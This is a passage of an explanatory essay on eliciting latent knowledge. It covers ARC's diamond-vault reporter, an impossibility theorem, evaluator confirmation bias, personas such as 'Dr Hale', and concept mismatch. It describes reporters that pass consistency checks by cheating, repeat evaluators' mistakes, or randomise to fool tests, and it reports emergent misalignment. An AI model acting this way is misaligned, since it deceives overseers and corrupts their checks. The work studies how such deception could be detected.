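Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that could defeat their check. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that the tester would find suspicious, and changes the answers, but not the predicted videos, until those correlations disappear.

The vault's numbers show how much room this leaves. Let t be the share of cases in which the reporter gives tampering, and d the share in which it gives a successful defence. To pass, the two must look independent and must together account for the videos in which the diamond looks safe, which make up half of the total:

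1 − (1 − t)(1 − d) = 0.5.

The true values, t = 49% and d = 1%, satisfy this equation to within rounding, but so do t = d = 29.3%, and t = 1% with d = 49%. A reporter with the last pair of values would tell the owners that nearly every diamond that looks safe is safe. Swapping t and d leaves the equation unchanged, so this check cannot distinguish tampering from a successful defence, just as the valve's constraints could not distinguish open from shut.

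Cheating this way takes work, which might make honesty easier. The reporter has to determine whether the owners overestimate or underestimate how often plans with feature X produce a safe-looking diamond, which could mean running the predictor on many other plans. If the tester picks the cases to compare at random, the reporter also lacks information about which other answers it has to match. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory that a questioner with limited computing power can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

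They also suggest that the reporter could avoid this computation by using a model of the world that is somewhat better than the owners' and far smaller than the predictor. In their illustration, this model is twice the size of the owners' model, while the predictor is a trillion times that size. The intermediate model would reveal many of the owners' mistakes with little computation.

They give two general reasons for suspecting that cheating is always possible and takes little enough effort to matter. First, if no false set of answers could pass, consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But in practice people seem to need other grounds for choosing between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. Second, passing depends mostly on what the owners can check, so cheating may take no more effort as the predictor grows, while translating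 takes more.

Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give honest reporters a large advantage. The point about rival stories seems stronger than the point about effort, though it shows only that a false set of answers could pass, not that training would produce one. The point about effort depends on how the effort needed to cheat and to translate grows in real models, which Christiano and colleagues don't measure.

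### What the impossibility theorem proves

This argument was informal in 2021, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned part of it into theorems. The paper's main example is a model that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Whether the sun was shining is a latent variable. It affects the measurements, but neither the model nor its developers observe it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but for sunshine they have only their own best guess.

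Friedl and colleagues describe this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which facts influence which others, and which also includes the model's answer and its reward. The model gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise, so no arrow runs directly from the sunshine to the reward. An answer counts as honest if the model considers it the most probable. A model counts as robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward, even when conditions shift.

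According to one theorem, a model that maximises its reward will repeat its evaluators' mistakes if it can learn to predict them. Suppose the developers assume that every warm, dry day is sunny, but 30 out of 100 such days are overcast, and the model can tell which ones from the wind. It earns a reward on 70 days if it answers honestly and on all 100 if it always answers "sunny", so a model that maximises its reward will give the wrong answer on the overcast days. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the developers misjudged one day in ten at random, honest answers would still earn a reward on about 90 days in 100, and no other policy would do better.

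The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. In that case, the goals "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would give" earn the same reward on every training example. But if, after training, wildfire smoke hides the sun on a warm, dry day and the developers would still judge the day sunny, the two goals lead to different answers. If the training method does not favor one model over another when both do perfectly in training, it may produce a model with either goal, so it cannot guarantee an honest one.

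The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or how often it would. Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption of indifference. If a method can return any model that does perfectly in training, and one of those models is a simulator, it follows almost immediately that the method may return the simulator. Real training methods usually favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias could make honesty more or less likely.

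The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, which might distinguish two models that give identical answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest such methods for future work but don't test any. Their other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier. They assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. Even under these assumptions, honesty is not guaranteed. Without the shared variables, the developers would also have to deal with a model whose concepts differ from ours.

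### Burns's reply and the randomising reporter

Collin Burns, who led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search, argued in 2022 that a human simulator might be fairly easy to identify by looking inside a model. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether a person would call it true, helps a language model predict text, but working out what Bill Gates in particular would think of every statement helps little. So a future model might consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. A researcher could find one, then search for another that doesn't correlate with it, and repeat this until they had found them all.

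Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing among eight takes three. Burns expected one to three bits to be enough, and thought that most of the problem would be solved even if it took ten bits, which can distinguish 1,024 candidates. Farquhar and colleagues were less hopeful because a model may track the opinions of many people and characters.

Burns also proposed a way to supply the missing bit without any labels. The researcher would test both features on questions that no person can answer but a very capable model can, and keep the one that is confident. On those questions, the feature for what a person would say should be about 50%, meaning "I don't know", while the feature for the model's own conclusion should be close to 0% or 100%.

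A reporter described in the Alignment Research Center's review would pass this test without being honest. Several entrants had proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two vaults produce identical videos but only one still contains the diamond, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator doesn't. The reviewers replied that a human simulator could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. It would use the seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, then answer every question as if that situation were real.

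Suppose a simulated person thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody tampered with the camera. The randomising reporter turns this into a firm "yes" for about half of such videos and a firm "no" for the rest. It therefore gives firm answers to the questions where Burns expected a simulated person to admit ignorance. Its answers about any one video agree because they all describe the same imagined situation, and repeating a question gives the same answer because the seed hasn't changed. Its answers about whether there was tampering are right about half the time.

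This is less damaging to Burns's proposal than it may seem. A reporter would learn to randomise if its training rewarded confident or varied answers. But Burns had in mind features that a model forms while learning to predict text, and learning to predict text gives the model no obvious reason to make its "what a person would say" feature more confident than people are. The problem would arise if developers used the test to train a reporter, not just to choose between existing features.

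Burns's test has a more basic difficulty with shared mistakes, because people can be confident when they are wrong. If the evaluators are all sure the supplement works, a simulated evaluator will be sure too. The researcher will then find two confident features that disagree and have no way to tell which one to keep.

### Evaluators who grow surer of wrong answers

People who check a model's answers can become more confident in its mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own probabilities for a question's two possible answers, then saw the answer of a GPT-4 model from 2023, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

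After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But they chose the right answer 74% of the time, and always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. Half of the participants also received the model's own suggestions for what to look up, and they did no better, at 73%. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

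Participants' notes help explain the result. When they found nothing against the model's answer, many counted that as support for it. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it is also consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. Doing so would raise their scores without helping them catch the model's mistakes on questions they knew nothing about.

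Errors of this kind are systematic, because anyone who knows the model's answer can predict which way the evaluators will lean. If developers trained a model on such judgements, they would probably reward some of its existing mistakes. Recchia and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study supports the premise of the theorem about learnable mistakes but doesn't test its conclusion. The participants were also laypeople who spent only a short time on specialist questions, and experts might do better.

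### Evidence that the evaluators did not have

A direct test of the vault model would use a sensor that played no part in judging its answers. Suppose there is a scale under the pedestal whose readings were never used by the evaluators or in training. If the scale reads zero while the camera shows a diamond, the model can be asked, "Is the diamond there?" A direct translator that has detected the theft would answer "no", a human simulator would answer "yes", and the scale reading would show which answer is right.

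This works only while the scale stays separate. If the evaluators use its readings to label answers, a human simulator can learn what people who see both the camera and the scale would conclude, and it will then miss any theft that fools both. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a system that searches for plans that look good may find ways to fool each new one. They also suggest training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't reliably infer what the evaluators can notice.

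Friedl and colleagues give a similar case for the weather model. The wind gauge jams, and every report now reads "no wind". If the developers judge answers by those reports, answering "no wind" always earns the reward. If they instead use observations from another station, a capable model does better by ignoring the jammed gauge and estimating the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is. The second station can expose a model that just repeats the report, but only on days when there is wind.

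Testers can also stage the tampering themselves. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera system with a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. An operator thinks of three and exploits number 9. An observer who sees the same video and plan thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any was exploited, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so testers can label the case correctly even though the video would fool an ordinary evaluator. If a direct translator detected 80% of such tricks, it would miss five in a row only about 3 times in 10,000, whereas a simulator of the observer would miss all five.

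Five misses would still not prove that the model was simulating anyone, because the predictor might have missed the tricks too. Christiano and colleagues regard a wrong answer as clear evidence of withheld knowledge mainly when the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event but denies that it happened.

Staged tests also cover only tricks that people can think of. A reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check for all hundred weaknesses would pass every test. It would still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human understands, even if the predictor had taken that property into account. Giving the operator AI assistance would let the tests cover more tricks but wouldn't remove the limit.

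Some facts that can't be observed at first become observable later. Friedl and colleagues' example is Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. If a model had been trained on astronomers' judgements before the discovery, a simulator would have given the astronomers' position, while a model that reported a better calculation of its own would have given a slightly different one and been marked wrong. Galle's observation could have shown which position was more accurate, if someone had recorded the model's answer beforehand.

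## A model that answers inside a fiction or a persona

A human simulator answers questions about the real world as its evaluators would. A model can instead answer from inside a frame (a setting, story or character), and its answers may then be right about the frame but wrong about the world. For example, "221B Baker Street" is where Sherlock Holmes lives, although he never existed. Such an answer is harmless when the person asking knows the question is about a story, but it can do harm when nobody has mentioned the frame.

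### Why a story can be as consistent as the world

The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, worked out what it takes for a statement to be true in a story. He treated storytelling as pretence. In a passage that García-Carpintero quotes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, Conan Doyle pretends to be a doctor named Watson who is publishing truthful memoirs. Lewis then considered possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been, and picked out those where somebody tells the same story as known fact. On his simplest account,

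A is true in the story if and only if A is true in every one of those worlds.

A possible world contains no contradictions, so a statement and its negation can't both be true in all of a story's worlds. If A is true in all of them and A entails B, then B is true in all of them too. The truths of a story are therefore closed under logical consequence, just as truths about the real world are. Probabilities over the story's worlds are consistent too. We can give each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and define p(A) as the total weight of the worlds where A is true. Either A or not-A is true in each world, so p(A) + p(not-A) = 1. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so p(A) ≤ p(B).

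A model that answers from the Holmes stories passes the negation probe, because it affirms that Holmes lives in Baker Street and rejects the statement that he doesn't. It also passes the entailment probe, because Baker Street is in London and the model affirms that he lives in London.

Much of what is true in a story never appears in its text. Conan Doyle didn't need to write that Holmes has two nostrils, or that the walk from Baker Street to Waterloo station takes longer than the walk to Paddington. To include such truths, Lewis proposed considering only the story's worlds that are most like ours. On this account, a story can differ from reality in a few respects and match it in all others, including its consistency. He also offered a version based on the worlds that best fit the shared beliefs of the storyteller's community. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and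 Belief Revision*, give the example of a medieval tale that never mentions the Sun circling the Earth, but in which it does because everyone at the time believed so. This second version suits a model that speaks as somebody from the past.

Stories also leave questions open. "Holmes has an even number of hairs" is true in some of the story's worlds and false in others. A model that answers "not true in the stories" to both "even" and "odd" appears to break the negation rule only if the tester forgets the words "in the stories". A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% satisfies the rule. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, argue against Lewis that there is a fact of the matter even about how many hairs Holmes has. A model that picked a number and kept to it would also satisfy the rule.

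Some stories contradict themselves. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Watson has a single war wound, which is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) suggest dividing such a story into consistent parts and counting as true whatever is true in at least one part. A model that followed this rule would affirm the shoulder, the leg and the single wound, but deny that Watson was wounded in both the shoulder and the leg. A probe that joins two of the affirmed statements with "and" would expose the inconsistency. Lewis's other rule, which counts only what is true in every part, keeps the story consistent but loses the location of the wound.

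Checking a story for internal consistency can't show where it differs from the real world. In one case, Holmes concludes that a viper reached its victim by climbing a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reports the objection that a Russell's viper can't climb ropes, and Lewis's reply that Holmes may have been wrong, since the story never quite confirms his solution. The story is consistent whether Holmes is right or wrong, so a reader needs to know about real snakes to notice the problem.

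### A character nobody announced

Suppose a company offers a medical assistant that answers as Dr Hale, a confident physician with sound views on everything except beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. Hale believes that a fungus on stored rice causes it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens note in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that this explanation was common in the early twentieth century. The real cause is a lack of vitamin B1, which milling removes from rice along with the bran. The company doesn't tell users about Hale, and the assistant never gives the name.

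Hale's doctrine can explain why people who live on white rice fall ill (the fungus grows on grain that has lost its bran), why they recover on brown rice (they have stopped eating the fungus), and why a varied diet protects them (it contains less rice). A tester who cross-examines the assistant will find no contradictions in the theory, so the assistant will pass every within-context probe.

The results of the cross-context probes depend on whether the frame can change. In the middle column of this table, the character comes from a hidden instruction that the company attaches only to its medical app.

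| What the tester compares | Hale only in the medical app | Hale in every session |
|---|---|---|
| Two users of the medical app | Fungus both times | Fungus both times |
| The medical app and a homework app built on the same model | Fungus, then vitamin B1 | Fungus both times |
| Medical advice and a program, written elsewhere, that flags risky diets | Fungus, then vitamin B1 | Fungus both times |

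Swapping users exposed the supplement model, but it reveals nothing in either column here because Hale's opinion doesn't depend on who is asking. Changing the setting works only in the middle column.

A character that is nearly always present is almost as hard to detect as one that is always present. If the character appears at random in 99% of sessions, ten fresh sessions will all give Hale's answer about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The tester would need about 300 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the other answer. If the character is always present, running more sessions won't help, because the tester will only be comparing Hale's answers with each other.

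Ordinary chat assistants already resemble the right-hand column in one respect, since their developers train them to answer as a single assistant character in every session. The false doctrine here is invented. A frame can also start unannounced in several ways. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) found that traits such as truthfulness stay fixed in some contexts and mirror the model's earlier behaviour in others, so a few false answers early in a conversation might keep a character going. Biographical details can evoke a person without naming them, and narrow training can change a model's character in ways its trainers never specified. Both appear in the role-play experiments below.

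### Frames that come from a prompt

The simplest frame is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a certain date had happened. Unlike a vintage model, a model given this instruction has to leave out things it knows. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models succeeded. Its tests on historical facts and their consequences used only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, so a failure meant that later knowledge had leaked into the answer, not that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

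When asked directly about a later change in the world, the models kept to the cutoff 65% to 81% of the time. They did worse when the later event mattered only indirectly, as it would in a question about how airlines would fare in 2020, with a cutoff in 2019. The table gives the share of these indirect questions that each model answered correctly under the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With two short reminders |
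|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The reminders had the model restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up events after the cutoff, which makes the model stop answering as if it knew nothing later.

They also built a test from 900 events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth, which asked whether a named event had ever occurred. The Llama model kept to the cutoff 67% of the time when it was set in the year of the event, and 75% of the time when it was set nine years before. On this test, step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 72% to 82%, and the two reminders raised it to 90%. However, the correct answer under every cutoff was "no", so a prompt that only made the model more inclined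 to answer "no" would also have raised the score.

Underwood and colleagues tested style as well as knowledge. They gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then trained a separate model to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates for real passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The researchers compared the two sets of estimates using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one example and 0.350 when it was given twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small vintage model, scored 0.006.

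Training changed the style much more than prompting did. After Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand period passages, the divergence fell to 0.002, low enough for the imitations to pass as real under the dating model. They then fine-tuned the same model on about 200 questions and answers from period books, on topics that people now understand differently, and tested it on expert readers, who were harder to fool. Each reader saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one that came from a real book. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned small model's 4%.

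Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 could have written. These models are old by current standards, and newer ones may stay in character better. But when a prompt sets up the character, questioning the model within the same context has a fair chance of finding a contradiction, because the model still has the knowledge that the character lacks.

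### Truth signals during role-play

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens inside a model that plays a character. The study used fifteen personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of an era. Each persona had 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, matched with 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, any difference in how the model treats the two sets reflects the character and not the facts.

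Sturgeon and colleagues created the personas in four ways:

- a prompt that describes the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- a longer process called Open Character Training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from reflections on itself as that character.

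For comparison, the study also covered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behavior much more widely. After training on bad medical advice, the Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions that weren't limited to medicine, up from none. This is the closest of the five to an unannounced frame, because nothing in the training describes a character.

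To read the models' internal states, the researchers trained a classifier on 800 true and 800 false statements. Unlike CCS, it relies on correct labels. They scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model maintained the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

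| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The internal signal didn't flip in any row. After fine-tuning on 300 answers, the falsehoods that a persona would have believed scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era. Those falsehoods already had most of that score before training, presumably because the classifier rates plausible falsehoods as partly true. Prompts and biographical facts lowered the scores of both sets of falsehoods, but the believed ones fell less, so the shift was again small. Models with these lighter personas also stood by the false claims less often than the fine-tuned models did.

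A model may give way to a doubtful user even when it is right, but that alone doesn't explain a figure as low as 14%, because the same fine-tuned models stood by true statements from the era 65% of the time. The models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, as if Darwin had changed his mind about the aether.

Models given Open Character Training went further, denying modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Emergent misalignment produced the largest internal shift, but its row uses different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so the numbers in the second column aren't strictly comparable. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether extra training explained the misaligned models' difference, but it remained when they matched the amount of training.

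### False beliefs or false statements

According to the psychologist Angeline Lillard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction, a pretender must be aware of both the real situation and the imagined one, "or else (s)he is mistaken, not pretending". By this standard, a model that writes "in 1914, it is not yet known that" is pretending, or at least doing what pretenders do. The personas created by fine-tuning on 300 answers also look more like performance than belief, because the model's internal states still mostly separate true from false and it drops the false claims easily. The evidence is mixed for the models that went through Open Character Training.

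Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour alone, counting a model as having a coherent belief when it affirms A, affirms that A entails B, and then affirms B. By that measure, both Hale and anyone who plays Hale well believe in the fungus. They acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a more demanding behavioural test. They ask whether one number z, read as the model's degree of belief, can predict many different kinds of response. For 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments) they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and hypothetical bets. In one version of their model, the chance that the language model acts depends on how far z exceeds the threshold τ that the instructions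 imply:

logit P(act) = α + β·(logit z − logit τ), where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)].

For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the responses put the other responses in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of such models, at least in these settings.

This method would also attribute a belief to Hale. Suppose the instructions are to destroy a rice store if the chance that the rice causes beriberi through a fungus exceeds one in three. With α = 0 and β = 2, a z of 0.9 gives a 99.7% chance of destroying the store, and a z of 0.1 gives 4.7%. If Hale answers every question, the fitted z will be near 0.9 and will predict his bets as well as his advice. But it wouldn't show whether anything in the model represents the fungus theory as false.

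One way to resolve this is to ask whose belief it is. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates: the underlying model, a single conversation, and the model while it inhabits a persona. In their own experiment, which concerned conversations, they let a model reason for a while, branched the conversation, and compared the beliefs on each branch. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. If Hale appears only in the medical app, it seems best to assign the fungus theory to the persona, because the same model gives the right cause elsewhere. If Hale is always present and the model's internal states also treat the theory as true, there is little reason to call it a performance. The model is then wrong in the same way as the dosing model, however the error arose.

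### What could expose the frame

The obvious first step is to ask the model to drop any role and answer again. This probably works on many lightly trained characters, which gave up most of their false claims after a single expression of doubt. But a model may have instructions never to leave the character, or may have learned the doctrine without learning that it belongs to a role. A model that says it has stepped out of character could also be playing a character who steps out. In his postscripts, Lewis describes a similar case, in which a singer pretends to be Ugly Dave, a stockman telling boastful lies. Lewis admits that he can't explain how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending.

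The tester can next ask about the present situation, such as today's date, recent news, or what kind of system is answering, and check the answers against a calendar or a newspaper. These questions would quickly expose a model playing Darwin. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked prompted personas five questions about details such as name, birthplace and era, the personas answered in character every time. Such questions wouldn't expose a model playing a modern Hale, who knows the date and has only one false doctrine. A wrong date also doesn't prove that there is a frame, since ordinary models have out-of-date knowledge too.

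Real choices might separate pretence from belief, because people who pretend don't usually act on the pretence outside the game. The tester could give the assistant a real budget for preventing beriberi and see whether it orders vitamins or fungicide. If it preaches about the fungus but orders vitamins, the doctrine looks like a performance. However, a model may not be able to tell a real order from an exercise, and a model thoroughly trained to play Hale may order fungicide because Hale would. Mismatched words and actions don't prove pretence even in people. The encyclopedia's entry describes patients with Capgras syndrome, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative yet treat the supposed impostor kindly. The test could also leave patients without vitamins if the model acts on the false doctrine and nobody reviews its order first.

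Internal states might reveal the character directly. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction that separates what a persona's era believed from what it rejected, and it was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth. So "Darwin would agree" and "this is true" can be separate signals. But they needed to know who the persona was and what that person believed to find the first direction, and nobody knows this about an unannounced character. A search without labels could also pick out the character's opinion, as happened with Alice's unstated view about companies.

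Training can also change how a model represents truth. In the Llama models that went through Open Character Training, the truth direction had a cosine of only 0.40 with the original one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A classifier built on the original model confirmed the rise in the character's false beliefs but not the fall in belief in modern truths, while a retrained classifier confirmed both. Format also matters. When the statements appeared in a chat, the original classifier still ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in a late layer of the Llama model, but did no better than chance in some earlier layers. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that such classifiers may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

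Training records can reveal a frame that questioning does not. They include hidden instructions, fine-tuning examples and any written description of the character. Outsiders may not have access to them, and even full access may not be enough. The misaligned models' records would show bad medical advice or, in one case, insecure computer code, but nothing about the atrocities those models became more likely to deny. If Hale's records listed the fungus doctrine, they would be easier to interpret, but they would show only where the doctrine came from. To show that it is wrong, someone would have to feed birds clean, freshly milled white rice. The birds would stay healthy if Hale were right, but they fall ill.

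## A model whose concepts differ from ours

Dr Hale's assistant uses "beriberi" in the same sense as doctors do, but has a false belief about the disease. A model can also mislead because it uses a word for a different property than we do. Its answers may then all be true in its sense of the word, while some are false in the user's.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the original argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if somebody examined it before a certain future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. Both words fit the evidence, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be blue.

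Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it depends on which words we start with. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined by then", so our word would contain the date. Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions, which he called entrenchment. A model has a different history from ours, so different properties may be entrenched in it.

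### A thousand bridges

The alternative property need not be as odd as grue. Suppose a model looks at photographs of bridges and reports whether each one is sound. Engineers mean by this that the bridge bears its design load. In the model, the word has attached to bridges that show no cracks in photographs. For 1,000 bridges, the two properties overlap like this:

| | Bears its design load | Does not | Total |
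|---|---|---|---|
| No cracks in photographs | 890 | 12 | 902 |
| Cracks in photographs | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

The two meanings agree on 890 + 90 = 980 bridges. The 12 weak bridges without visible cracks have rusted cables inside the concrete, and the 8 strong bridges with cracks have only surface damage. Despite 98% agreement, the model calls 12 of the 102 weak bridges sound, more than one in nine.

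Suppose the developers trained the model on 100 of these bridges, correctly labeled by engineers, and included none of the 20 exceptions. A random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about 12% of the time, and a random sample of 300 would miss them less than 0.1% of the time. But developers may well choose clear cases because they are the easiest to label, so even a large training set could miss the exceptions. Without the exceptions, both meanings fit every training example, and the model would probably learn to detect cracks because they are easier to find in a photograph than strength is.

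The model's answers are consistent. If it labels a bridge "sound", it answers "no" when asked whether the bridge is unsound. It also labels each span of that bridge "sound", because a bridge that shows no cracks shows none in any part. For a bridge picked at random from the thousand, it gives a 90.2% chance of "sound" and a 9.8% chance of "unsound", which add up to 100%. It gives every user the same answers. If "sound" means "shows no cracks", all of these answers are true, so they can't contradict each other, just as the dosing model's answers can't.

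An engineer who asked about strength could still think the model was contradicting itself. If the model used "bears its design load" as engineers do, and knew about the rusted cables, it would call a bridge sound and also say that the bridge can't bear its design load. So we assume that the model learned "strong", "safe" and "bears its design load" from the same photographs and labels, and that it applies all of them according to the cracks, as it does "sound".

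Suppose a bridge with a design load of 40 tonnes has a cracked girder that would fail at 25 tonnes. The model calls the bridge unsound, which is correct in either sense. After somebody paints over the cracks, the model calls it sound, although the girder would still fail at 25 tonnes. Other changes can also make a bridge sound in one sense but not the other.

| Change to the bridge | Model's verdict | Strength |
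|---|---|---|
| Paint over the cracks in a weak girder | Unsound → sound | Unchanged |
| Draw false cracks on a strong girder | Sound → unsound | Unchanged |
| Cut a cable hidden inside the concrete | Sound → sound | Falls |

Comparing the two verdicts on the painted bridge is still a consistency probe. It succeeds where the other probes failed because the tester uses a fact about bridges, that paint doesn't add strength. The comparison shows that one of the verdicts must be wrong in the engineers' sense, but not which one.

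Settling that takes an outside observation, such as a load test. Engineers add weight in stages and measure how far the girder bends. If it bends well beyond its design limit at 20 tonnes, they stop the test and know the second verdict was the wrong one.

### Translating between two pictures of the world

Correcting one dictionary entry would fix the problem with "sound". Paul Christiano, the first author of the report on the diamond vault, has also considered a model that divides up the whole world differently from the way people do. People think of a bag as holding a certain number of rigid objects, but such a model might track small parts that can merge and separate. It might also group plants in a way that doesn't treat trees as a basic kind.

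Let ω be an observation available to both, such as a video, and q a question in ordinary language. Let c be a map that turns a description of the world in the model's terms into one in ours. Christiano compared two ways of answering:

intended answer = Answer(q, c(what the model infers from ω))

human's answer = Answer(q, what a person would infer from ω)

The first is the direct translator from the vault case, and the second is the human simulator. The map c is the translator's dictionary. It would have to sort every arrangement of small parts into objects and classify every plant as a tree or not.

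Even a perfect translation from the model's concepts to ours loses information. Suppose the model tracks bacteria, but people only have the concept of being sick. The translation leaves out which bacteria live where, so their effects look random. In some cases there is also no correct translation. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, the way people use the word "sick" doesn't settle whether she is sick. Christiano thought it would be better for a model to describe such a situation than to force it into a yes or no.

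Suppose a bridge holds a stationary load of 40 tonnes but fails when a much lighter crowd walks across in step. Engineers who had never thought about rhythm would not have decided whether such a bridge counts as sound. Two maps could classify every previous bridge the same way and still classify this one differently, and a load test with a parked lorry wouldn't distinguish them. The useful answer is that the bridge holds a stationary load and fails under a rhythmic one.

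Christiano was fairly optimistic about alien concepts, though not confident, and worried more about observations that mislead people. His main reason for optimism was that events people can't describe are a problem only if they have consequences people can describe. Engineers may be unable to describe the crowd's rhythm, but they can describe the bridge falling down, and a model that understands the rhythm can predict the fall. The argument helps less when the consequences come late, because people can't check today whether a bridge will collapse in thirty years, even if the model's prediction is translated into terms they understand.

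### Evidence from photographs and chess

Real image classifiers have learned to apply words like "cat" partly on the basis of patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough that an existing network put each one into a different, randomly chosen class. If the network now classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people. The new network classified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes, so the invisible patterns carried real information about the classes. The labels from a network that uses these patterns match people's on ordinary photographs but differ when someone edits the patterns,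 a problem similar to the bridge model's with paint.

In chess, researchers have gone further and tried to teach people a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal states. They took pairs of states, one (z⁺) from a line of play that the program's search preferred and one (z⁻) from a line that it rejected, and looked for a direction that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible while satisfying

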